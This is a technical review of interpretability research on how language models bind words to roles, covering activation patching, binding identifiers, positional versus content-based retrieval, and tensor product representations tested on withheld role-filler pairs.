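A clearly positive logit difference for two towns would count against a gate that admits only first names. It would not rule out a broader gate for proper nouns or for anything that can send a letter. The invented words would only partly address this, because the model may treat them as names based on the sentence. A difference near zero would count against a role computation that covers towns, provided the model can copy those towns and the sentence is natural. If the town receives the letter and the model still gives it a higher logit than the name, that would count against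 a proxy. An intermediate result, such as 3.5 for names and 1.5 for towns, would suggest that category strengthens the rule without fully controlling whether it applies.

Attention can show where a failure begins. On the original task, the S-Inhibition Heads place an average of 51% of their attention on the second mention of the giver, and the Name Mover Heads place 59% of theirs on the receiver. If the Duplicate Token Heads do not connect the two mentions of Cairo, the model is failing to detect the repetition. If they do connect them, and the S-Inhibition Heads attend normally, but the Name Mover Heads do not attend to either town, the likely cause is a gate at the copying stage. If the model answers correctly even though the Name Mover Heads do not attend to the towns, other heads must be doing the copying, and the published circuit would cover only names, while the model also handles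 towns.

Attention alone cannot prove that category causes the difference. A tester could subtract the average internal vector for towns from the average for names, at the same layer and position, and add the result to the vectors for both Lisbon and Cairo. This should raise the logit difference if category acts as a gate, because later heads would then process both towns as names. It should have little effect if the model computes roles without using category.

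One way to test for a part like the hypothetical head G is to run the 26-head circuit on sentences with two names, but mean-ablate the other heads with averages from sentences about three towns. If the logit difference fell well below its value with the usual averages, the ablated heads may have been supplying a name feature. The town averages could also disrupt the circuit in other ways, so a more convincing test would be to run the circuit on sentences about towns and check whether averages from sentences about names improve its answers.

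## Changing a token's role while the token stays the same

A researcher can also separate role from category without changing the fillers. Suppose "Mary" is the receiver in one sentence and the giver in another. The token and its learned category are the same in both, so any difference between the model's internal vectors for "Mary" must come from the rest of the sentence. If the researcher uses activation patching to copy one of these vectors into the other sentence, and the model's answer changes to fit the new role, neither the token's identity nor its category can explain the change.

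This is evidence against category as a proxy for role, but not against category as a gate, because "Mary" would pass the same gate in both sentences. A token's place and the right answer also tend to change along with its role, so the researcher has to choose sentences in which role, place and answer would each have a different effect. The patch also has to come late enough in the sentence, because a language model processes text from left to right, and its vector for the first "Mary" contains nothing about who gives the drink later.

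### One word in two roles

Yang and colleagues applied this method to ABA and ABB patterns in Llama3-70B, a pretrained model from Meta. Each prompt had two complete examples of a pattern and the first two tokens of a third. The researchers drew random English tokens from the model's vocabulary and never used the same token in two examples. The model completed the third example correctly in 95% of the 2,000 prompts.

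For the patching, they built pairs of prompts like this:

ABA prompt: A₁ B₁ A₁ / A₂ B₂ A₂ / A₃ B₃

ABB prompt: B₁ A₁ A₁ / B₂ A₂ A₂ / B₃ A₃

If A₁ is "lamp" and B₁ is "river", the first example is "lamp river lamp" in one prompt and "river lamp lamp" in the other. Both examples contain "lamp" twice and "river" once, and both end in "lamp". But the last "lamp" has role A in the first prompt, where it repeats the first word, and role B in the second, where it repeats the second word.

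The right answer to both prompts is A₃. If a patch carries the role from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt, the model should treat "A₃ B₃" as the start of an ABB example and answer B₃. A patch that only carried over the ABB prompt's answer would leave the answer as A₃.

A second pair of prompts keeps the rule and changes the answer:

First prompt: A₁ B₁ A₁ / A₂ B₂ A₂ / A₃ B₃

Second prompt: A₁ B₁ A₁ / A₂ B₂ A₂ / B₃ A₃

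The missing token has role A in both prompts, but it is A₃ in the first and B₃ in the second. Moving a representation of the role should have no effect, while moving a representation of the word should change the answer to B₃.

Yang and colleagues measured each patch with a causal mediation score:

*s* = (*f*(*c*\*)[*y*\*] − *f*(*c*\*)[*y*]) − (*f*(*c*)[*y*\*] − *f*(*c*)[*y*])

Here *c* is the first prompt, *c*\* is the same prompt with the patch, and *f*(*c*)[*y*] is the model's logit for the token *y*. The original answer is *y*, and *y*\* is the answer that the patch should produce. If the logit for B₃ is 4 below that for A₃ before the patch and 1 above it afterward, *s* is 1 − (−4) = 5. If it only rises to 1 below, *s* is 3 even though the answer stays the same. The score measures how far a patch moves the model, whereas the flip rate for role vectors in small networks counts changed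 answers. The researchers averaged *s* over 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly, and over both rules.

Patching role information had an effect in early layers, at the last token of each complete example, and then in middle layers, at the end of the prompt. Patching word information had an effect in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. Yang and colleagues then patched individual attention heads and found three kinds of head, one for each stage.

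*Symbol abstraction heads* attend from the last token of an example to the token it repeats, which is the first one in ABA and the second in ABB. The researchers hypothesize that these heads copy the earlier token's position in the example rather than its identity, so that "lamp" receives a label equivalent to A or B. *Symbolic induction heads* attend from the end of the prompt to the last token of each complete example, and use the labels there to predict which role comes next. *Retrieval heads* then attend to the token with that role in the incomplete example and promote it as the answer.

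The symbolic induction heads overlap strongly with heads that produce *function vectors*, which represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates (*r* = 0.82). They are mostly not the ordinary induction heads that continue repeated text, since scores for symbolic and ordinary induction barely correlate (*r* = 0.13). The overlap with function-vector heads makes their output harder to interpret. At the end of these prompts, "the next role is A" and "the rule is ABA" are equivalent, so the patch cannot show whether a head predicts a role or labels the whole task.

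In the ablation experiments, the researchers disabled heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For all three kinds of head, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost every head to get the same result. The model therefore needs the high-scoring heads for the task.

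They also compared the heads' outputs across prompts that varied both the rule and the order of the final two tokens. The similarity between outputs should depend on whether the role is the same if a head represents roles, or on whether the token is the same if it represents words. For retrieval heads, it depended on the token. For symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads, it depended mostly on the role, but their outputs were also somewhat more alike when the token was the same, so they kept some information about its identity.

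Yang and colleagues suggest that this leftover information might explain some *content effects*, in which a model reasons better about some subjects than others even though the logic is the same. They did not test this by comparing different kinds of content. Information about a token's identity can include its category, so category might still make the rule work better for some words than others.

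### What random tokens leave open

Because the tokens are random, any word could appear in either role, so category cannot be a proxy for role in this task. The random tokens are also evidence against a narrow gate, such as one that admits only first names. Two random tokens rarely belong to the same small category, so such a gate would have blocked nearly every prompt.

But random sampling averages over categories without comparing them. Suppose the model fails whenever the incomplete example contains a token from some category that makes up 1% of the tokens. This would affect only about 2% of prompts, so the model could still score 98%. The 5% of prompts that Llama3-70B got wrong may be spread evenly over all kinds of token or concentrated in a few, and the overall accuracy doesn't show which. The patching results don't show this either, because the researchers patched only prompts the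 model had answered correctly, which would exclude any that a gate had blocked.

A tester could keep the two complete examples, fill the incomplete one with names, towns, numbers or fragments of words, and compare accuracy across these kinds. The tester could also estimate the difference between two roles from prompts about one kind of thing and apply it to prompts about another.

### Binding identifiers and whether they transfer

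Feng and Steinhardt (2023) ran roughly this kind of experiment on lists of facts in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They gave models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to connect Bob with Thailand and not with France.

Feng and Steinhardt propose that it does so with *binding identifiers*, which are vectors that mark the members of a pair:

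vector for a name = *f*(name) + *b*(*k*)

vector for a country = *g*(country) + *d*(*k*)

Here *k* is the pair's number, and *b*(*k*) and *d*(*k*) are its identifiers. The model finds Bob's country by looking for the one whose identifier matches Bob's.

To test this, they averaged over 500 samples to estimate the difference between the identifiers of the first and second pairs in LLaMA-30B. They added this difference to the vector for "France" and subtracted it from the vector for "Thailand", which should make the model answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. Accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the identifiers of the two names had the same effect, and swapping those of both the names and the countries restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length barely changed accuracy. The words stayed the same throughout,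 so neither their identity nor their category can explain the reversed answers.

The researchers then tested whether identifiers estimated on one task work on another. In texts with three names and three countries, they replaced the differences between the identifiers with differences estimated from a range of tasks.

| Source of the identifiers | What the source task binds | Accuracy on names and countries |
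|---|---|---|
| Same task | Names and countries | 88% |
| All names listed before the countries | Names and countries | 87% |
| Favorite foods | Names and foods | 80% |
| Colored shapes | Colors and shapes | 71% |
| Biographies | Names and descriptions | 47% |
| Random vectors | Nothing | 31% |

Guessing would give 33%. The result for colored shapes is the most informative, because that task contains neither names nor countries. Identifiers learned from colors and shapes recovered most of the lost accuracy, so much of the signal does not depend on category. The drop from 88% to 71% may mean that some of the signal does depend on category, but it may also be because the shape sentences reverse the order of the two items, as in "The square is green". The figure for biographies is probably low because each description is about a sentence long, and Feng and Steinhardt did not expect an intervention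 on a single token of it to work.

Identifiers that transfer from shapes to names do not show that the model would bind two towns to each other. In the target sentences, a name always filled one slot and a country the other, so the identifier only had to record which pair an item belonged to. The item's category already showed whether it was the person or the place. Every swap would still succeed if the model used a gate that limited answers to countries.

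Not all models use this mechanism for every task, either. In a multiple-choice task with labels such as "C: Negative", a different model seemed to store the label directly in the vector for the option. Moving the vectors for the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it was almost enough to reverse the model's answers. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*. It uses the label's content instead of an abstract marker.

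### Looking up an answer by its order

Binding identifiers don't specify what the number *k* stands for. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that *k* can stand for just order. In the paper's stories, two people each act on a different object. For instance, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes an object contains.

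Prakash and colleagues find that Llama-3-70B-Instruct marks each person, object and drink with an *ordering identifier*, which records whether it came first or second among items of its type. The model uses these identifiers in what the researchers call a *lookback*, in which it copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to information the model may need later. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head at the later token matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the information stored there.

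Answering a question about Carla's cup takes two lookbacks. The model first uses the ordering identifiers of Carla and the cup to find the identifier of the matching drink, which is "second". It then uses "second" to find the word "coffee".

To test the last step, the researchers patched the vector of the colon that ends the prompt, a token that is the same in both runs. In the other story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. Patching any layer from 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer" to the original question. That answer is wrong for both stories, but beer is the first drink in the original, as tea is in the other. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The colon's vector therefore holds a pointer to "the first drink" in the middle layers and the drink itself in the later ones.

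Another of their experiments separates order from role. They used two stories with the same facts, in which Bob has the beer and Carla the coffee, but reversed the order of the sentences in the second. They then replaced the vectors for "beer" and "coffee" in the original story with those from the reversed story. Beer comes first in the original story and second in the reversed one, and coffee does the opposite. When they made this replacement in layers 33 to 38, the model tended to answer that Carla's cup contains beer. Beer is Bob's drink in both stories, so if its vector had encoded "Bob's drink", the answer would have stayed "coffee". The patch instead changed the drink's place in the order.

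The model still gets the unpatched stories right, because it looks up Carla's number and then looks for the drink with that number. The study included only two-person stories that the model answered correctly. With two items, each is either first or second, which is the easiest case for a mechanism that relies on order.

### Retrieval by place, by word or by pointer

Longer lists show that order is not enough. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 clauses, and distinguished three ways to retrieve an answer. They used pairs of prompts like these:

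Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?

Other: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They moved the vector of the last token from the other prompt into the original. Each mechanism predicts a different answer.

| Mechanism | What the moved vector records | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | Jam |
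| Lexical | The queried word, "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |
| No effect | – | Tea |

The reflexive mechanism is the least intuitive. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model can retrieve this pointer from "tea" and follow it to "Tim". It cannot search for a name marked with "tea", because it reads from left to right and the vector for "Tim" therefore cannot contain anything about tea.

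In the example above, a vector that already contained the answer "pie" would have the same effect as a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" in the other prompt with "cod", which was not in the original prompt. Patching at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", presumably because the pointer had no "cod" to point to. Patching one layer later did, because the vector then held the answer itself.

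With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from nearby clauses. The lexical mechanism mattered more when the answer was the last item in its clause, and the reflexive mechanism mattered more when the answer was the first.

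The researchers combined the three in a formula for the score of the candidate in clause *i*:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*ₚ · *N*(*i*; *p*, σ(*p*)²) + *w*ₗ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ · [*i* = *r*]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. *N* is a bell curve centered on *p*, and its width σ(*p*) is larger when *p* is in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights *w* come from fitting the formula to the model's behavior. The lexical weight varies with *l* and the reflexive weight with *r*.

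For a 2-billion-parameter model on one task, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version with only an exact position scored 0.44, which was worse than the 0.50 from giving every clause the same probability. The studies by Feng and Steinhardt and by Prakash and colleagues used two or three groups of items, where position is a much more reliable guide.

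The lexical mechanism uses the content of the word in the question, and the reflexive mechanism uses the identity of the answer. Positional retrieval and ordering identifiers use only position. Binding identifiers are harder to classify. The model seems to assign them in order, but Feng and Steinhardt found that changing the tokens' apparent positions afterward had little effect on which items the model paired.

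Using content in this way differs from using category. The lexical mechanism matches "Ann" in the question with "Ann" in the list, and would match "Lisbon" with "Lisbon" just as well if nothing else interfered. Replacing a word everywhere preserves the match, so the mechanism can satisfy the relabelling equation for any filler.

These experiments don't test whether a model can track a token's role when the same token can fill different roles. In all ten tasks, each slot had its own set of 23 to 80 words, so a model could always use category to narrow down the answer. A harder test would be "Ann trusts Joe, Joe trusts Tim, Tim trusts Ann. Whom does Joe trust?" The same names fill both slots, so category doesn't help. Matching the word "Joe" isn't enough either, because it occurs in two clauses and the model has to pick the one in which Joe does the trusting.

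### Place as a third explanation

A model's training affects how much it relies on position. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on texts that listed up to eight colored shapes and gave each shape a label. When asked about "red", the network had to find the red shape and then its label. Its accuracy was 100% on lists of up to eight shapes but averaged 37.2% on longer ones.

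The researchers then trained the network on pictures of the shapes instead of written lists, and after that on a mix of pictures and text. It still never saw more than eight shapes in training, but its accuracy on longer written lists rose to 69.5%. Using the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, they found that the original network relied almost entirely on position in its last layer, while the network trained on images relied mainly on content. They argue that a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position is not useful and the network has to connect the color with the shape.

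Image encoders turn each picture into many tokens, so the second network's training also covered a wider range of positions. To check whether this explained the gain, Buzeta and colleagues inserted meaningless tokens into the text-only training. Accuracy on longer lists rose to 57.5%, so part of the gain could come from the wider range, but the network still relied mainly on position.

The same shift appears in Qwen, a family of pretrained models with text-only and vision versions. In all three generations, the ratio of content-based to positional retrieval was higher in the vision version than in the text-only version, at 1.50 versus 1.38 in Qwen 2, 1.28 versus 1.22 in Qwen 2.5 and 2.46 versus 1.82 in Qwen 3. The first two differences are small, and the versions may differ in other parts of their training. The text-only models already relied more on content than on position.

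Buzeta and colleagues call the content-based strategy "symbolic", which can cause confusion because Yang and colleagues use the same word for heads that carry information largely independent of which token fills a role. In the study of images, "symbolic" binding depends on exactly which color or shape is present.

An index of an item's position, such as "second", is neither a category nor a role. A name, a town or a product code can come second, and the second person in a sentence may give the drink or receive it, depending on the wording. A model that relied on position would therefore pass every test with held-out or cross-category fillers, and even a role swap, as long as the sentences kept the same form.

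An index can still be part of a role computation. In the story about Carla, the model works out from the question which number it needs, then uses that number to find the drink. This differs from learning that the answer always comes second and ignoring the sentence's meaning. The two strategies give the same answers until the tester reorders the items but keeps their relations the same.

A model that computes an index correctly for some places may not do so for others. The text-only network of Buzeta and colleagues could find the right place among eight, but a ninth place was as new to it as a word absent from its training. Changing only the fillers would not have revealed this limit.

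In the ABA and ABB patterns, a token's position and role are almost impossible to separate because position defines the patterns. The last token in "lamp river lamp" repeats both the first token of its example and the token two positions back. Adding a word to some examples, as in "lamp river stone lamp", would show which of these relations the symbol abstraction heads use.

A tester can vary the length, order and category of lists of facts separately. If accuracy falls when a list of familiar names gets longer, but not when towns replace the names in a short list, the model probably depends on position. If accuracy falls only when towns replace the names, the model more likely depends on category.

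## Fitting a role-and-filler description and testing it on withheld pairs

Patching a fixed token can show that a model represents the token's role, but not how it combines the token with the role. The model might represent "Mary as receiver" by combining a vector for Mary with a receiver vector that it uses for every name. Or it might have a separate vector for each combination, so that "Mary as receiver" and "Susan as receiver" have nothing in common. In the first case, researchers can predict the vector for a new combination from its parts. They can test for this by fitting an equation to the model's internal vectors and checking its predictions for combinations left out of the fit.

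### Binding words to roles by multiplication

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) defined the kind of equation that such tests use. Each filler and each role has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, the method multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table called their *tensor product*. Adding the tables for all the pairs in a sentence gives the sentence's *tensor product representation*.

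Suppose that John gives Mary a drink, and that the vectors are

John = (1, 3), Mary = (2, 1)

giver = (1, 0), receiver = (1, 1)

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as giver | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Mary as receiver | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Sum | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |

John's first number is 1, so the first row of his table is 1 × (1, 0). His second number is 3, so the second row is 3 × (1, 0).

To find out who gave the drink, we need a vector whose dot product with "giver" is 1 and with "receiver" is 0. A dot product multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results. The vector (1, −1) meets both conditions. Its dot products with the rows of the sum are 3 − 2 = 1 and 4 − 1 = 3, which give John's vector, (1, 3). The vector (0, 1) does the same for the receiver and gives Mary's vector, (2, 1). *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that such vectors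 always exist if the role vectors are linearly independent, which means no role vector is a sum of multiples of the others.

If Mary gave John the drink instead, the rows of the sum would be 3, 1 and 4, 3, so the representation depends on who did what. Adding the four vectors directly would lose this information, as averaging a sentence's token vectors can.

The vector for "giver" is the same whichever word fills the role. A model that used this scheme for every word could represent Lisbon as the giver as soon as it had a vector for Lisbon.

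### From an equation to a working substitute

R. Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Smolensky ask in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* whether ordinary networks learn such representations without anyone designing them to. Their method, DISCOVER, extends one that *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) introduced for recurrent networks. It has four steps:

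1. Choose a set of roles, such as a letter's position counted from both ends of a list.
2. Run the network on many inputs and save its internal vectors.
3. Fit the equation *E* = *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b* to those vectors. Here *f*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the filler and role vectors, ⊗ is the tensor product, and *W* and *b* turn the summed table into a vector of the right length. Training adjusts all of these to bring *E* as close as possible to the network's own vector.
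4. Put *E* in place of the network's vector, let the rest of the network run, and count how often the whole output is still correct.

The researchers first tried this on small feed-forward networks, recurrent networks and two kinds of transformer, which copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the two ends, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. When the roles were positions counted from both ends, average accuracy after the substitution was at least 97.3% for every combination of network and task.

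The number of roles does not explain this success. Defining each letter's role by its two neighbors gave 729 roles instead of 21, but the fit was always worse. Giving every letter the same role also fit badly, except for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, whose output therefore did not depend on the input order.

The researchers then studied seven language models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. They took the vector at the period after a list or sentence and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from it. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder always reconstructed the text correctly, from both the models' own vectors and the fitted ones.

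This seems to conflict with Denning and colleagues' finding that such vectors contain little information about who did what. But for sentences with more varied structures, roles based on word position fitted the period vectors much better than roles based on syntax. If these vectors mainly encode word order, a classifier could easily fail to recognize the same agent in a sentence with a different structure. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different models.

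The most extensive tests used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in four domains: arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The model solved problems such as 7 + −6 * 3, drew conclusions from syllogisms, and predicted the output of short Python programs. The language tasks were to make a sentence passive, change its tense, or turn it into a question. The researchers replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of each prompt at every layer. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

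These substitutions show that the rest of the model can use the fitted vectors, but not how the model works out which noun is the subject, because McCoy and colleagues assigned the roles using their own rules. The description can also supply information that the model's own vector has partly lost. On the more varied sentences, the decoder was right 71% of the time with vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96% of the time with the fitted vectors. The researchers conclude that the model implements the structure only approximately.

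### Predicting combinations the fit has not seen

The equation can fit well even if fillers and roles are not separate parts. With enough dimensions, it can give every pair its own cell in the table, and *W* can then assign any vector to each cell, which makes the tensor product equivalent to a list of pairs.

To rule this out, the researchers withheld some pairs while fitting the description. For the letter networks, A never came first, B never came second, and so on up to F in sixth place. They also withheld the same pairs counting from the end of the list. They then tested the description on lists that contained these pairs.

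Their baseline assumes that the description reveals which fillers are present but nothing about where the withheld ones belong. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the pairs for A, C and D are new. The known pairs put M, Q and W in their places, which leaves three letters and three gaps. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to fill the gaps, and only one is right. In general, *n* withheld pairs give

baseline = 1/*n*!

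The chance of matching all the withheld pairs correctly by guessing is 100% for one pair, because elimination leaves only one answer. It falls to 50% for two pairs, about 17% for three, 4% for four and 0.8% for five. Only results with at least two withheld pairs can therefore show systematic binding.

The table gives some results from a preliminary round, which the researchers used to tune the fit.

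| Vectors | Withheld pairs | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, interleaving | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, periods | 5 | 86% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1, periods | 5 | 90% | 0.8% |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 94% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS, code and the three language tasks | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 43% | 50% |

The final tests used different withheld pairs. When one input contained several of them, the description did far better than the baseline for almost every network, including in the middle layers of all seven language models. In the first layer of some models, it did no better than the baseline.

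The standard transformer trained to interleave letters was one exception. It had scored 100% in the preliminary round, which used only the pairs for B and E, but it did not clearly beat the baseline on the pairs for A, C, D and F. Its vectors may be systematic for only some combinations, or the fit may be unreliable.

Arithmetic on GPT-OSS was the other exception, and its result is worse than it looks in the table. Guessing should be right more than half the time, because swapping two numbers that the problem multiplies together doesn't change the answer.

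A failure on withheld pairs may come from the fit rather than the model. For the period vectors of Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on five withheld pairs was 0% until the researchers added a penalty that pushes the filler and role vectors to use fewer dimensions. The penalty makes it harder for the description to store each pair separately, but does not change the model. Arithmetic also provides little data for the fit, because there are only ten digits and the fitting data omitted three of them in first place, three others in second place and another three in third.

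Success is easier to interpret, as the researchers showed with two networks whose structure they knew. One encoded lists with tensor products of random vectors, while the other gave each letter–position pair an unrelated random vector. They kept these encodings fixed and trained a decoder for each network, and both networks copied lists with over 99% accuracy. The fitted description worked well for both networks on familiar pairs, so success on those pairs is no evidence of systematic binding. On withheld pairs, it still worked for the first network but failed completely for the second, so success on several withheld pairs is strong evidence of systematic binding.

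### Moving an adjective from one noun to another

The equation also makes it possible to change one pair inside a vector and leave the others alone. Take the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and let *T*(role, filler) be the fitted vector for a pair. To move "polite" to the economists, the researchers replace the model's vector **h** with

**h** − *T*(object adjective, polite) + *T*(subject adjective, polite)

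They do this at every position and layer where information about "polite" should be according to the description. GPT-OSS should then respond as if the prompt had contained "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

| Change of role | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
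| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

Accuracy averaged 90.3% across 31 kinds of edit, some of which changed a filler instead of a role. Editing only the target words' vectors worked almost as well for changing a filler, but much less well for changing a role. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over more of the sentence than information about a word's identity.

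The edits might work by changing only a word's position in the sentence. To check this, the researchers compared two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the librarian shifts it from fifth place to eighth. But in the first sentence it moves from a phrase attached to the subject into the object, and in the second it moves from the object into a phrase attached to the object. If GPT-OSS tracked only word order, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other.

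The researchers tried this with prepositional phrases and relative clauses, moving adjectives in both directions. Edits that matched the sentence's structure succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. Edits that matched only the word order succeeded 0% to 7% of the time with prepositional phrases and 0% to 61% with relative clauses. Word order alone cannot explain the successful edits, although it seems to have some influence with relative clauses.

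The roles in these edits are grammatical, such as subject and object. Every input sentence had an active main clause, so the subject of that clause was always the one acting. The edits therefore do not show whether the model uses the same role for "the one acting" in active and passive sentences.

### What the withheld words had in common

In every case in the appendix on withheld pairs, the researchers fitted the description to examples in which other words or symbols of the same kind filled the role. For the periods of two-clause sentences, they chose from 80 occupation nouns, such as "spy" and "poet", and barred ten from each of the four noun positions, which other occupation nouns filled. In the Python task, they barred some letters from each place in a list, but other letters occurred there. They did the same with digits in arithmetic.

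A representation specific to one category could therefore also pass the test. For any one role, the fitted equation multiplies the filler's vector by a fixed matrix:

vector for filler *f* in role *r* = *M*ᵣ *f*

Suppose a model uses one matrix for people as subjects and another for towns as subjects. If all the sentences are about people, the fit will recover only the matrix for people, a systematic code that correctly predicts a withheld pair such as "poet as subject" but doesn't apply to towns.

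The test is still stronger than the usual one on held-out names, because success rules out the possibility that the model has a separate vector for every role-filler pair. With reversible sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", where either noun could fill either role, success also counts against the possibility that the model uses a word's category as a proxy for its role. It doesn't count against the possibility that the model has a gate that admits only words of one category.

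To detect such a gate, a tester would have to withhold an entire category from a role. Just adding towns to the sentences would not be enough, because the fit could use separate dimensions for people and towns. For example, the tester could fit the description to sentences in which people are both subjects and objects but towns are only objects, then test it on towns as subjects. If it correctly predicted several such pairs in a sentence, people and towns would have to share much of the same role code. A failure would be less informative, because it could also come from a failure of the fitting procedure.

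### Why systematic vectors do not guarantee correct answers

As in the usual tests on held-out names, the researchers withheld pairs only from their own analysis, not from the networks. The result therefore shows that a network's vector for a combination it was trained on follows a pattern shared with other combinations. The test does not measure behavior, so it does not show whether the network can handle a combination that was absent from its training.

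McCoy and colleagues recognize the gap and cite evidence that networks often generalize poorly to known words in new roles, including the "hedgehog" result in *COGS*. They suggest that a network may develop systematic representations only for combinations it has encountered.

The researchers illustrate this with word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word. In its vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". Later work has questioned this finding, but the researchers accept it for the sake of argument. Word2vec is only a lookup table, and nothing in its design makes the vectors fit this pattern. Training adjusts each vector separately. If "queen" had never occurred in the training text, its vector would not fit, however regular the others were. Similarly, a network might learn subject vectors for many nouns, all following one equation, but have no procedure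 for applying that equation to a noun it has seen only as an object.

This explains how both findings could be true, but it may not be the right explanation for a transformer. A transformer computes its vector for "doctor as subject" from the embedding of "doctor" and the surrounding words, rather than looking up a finished vector. It uses the same weights for other nouns, so the pattern could extend to new combinations, unless the weights depend on features that only familiar combinations have. McCoy and colleagues leave this question to future work.

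An experiment could address this by withholding the same pairs from both the network and the description. A researcher would train a network from scratch on text in which some nouns are never subjects, fit the description, and use it to predict the vectors for those nouns as subjects. Suppose the network gives wrong answers on sentences where those nouns are subjects. If replacing its vectors with the predicted ones corrects the answers, the later layers can use the new combination, but the network fails to form it. If the answers stay wrong, the later layers may be unable to use the combination, or the prediction may be poor. Repeating the substitution with pairs that were in the network's training text but were withheld when fitting the description would help separate these two explanations.
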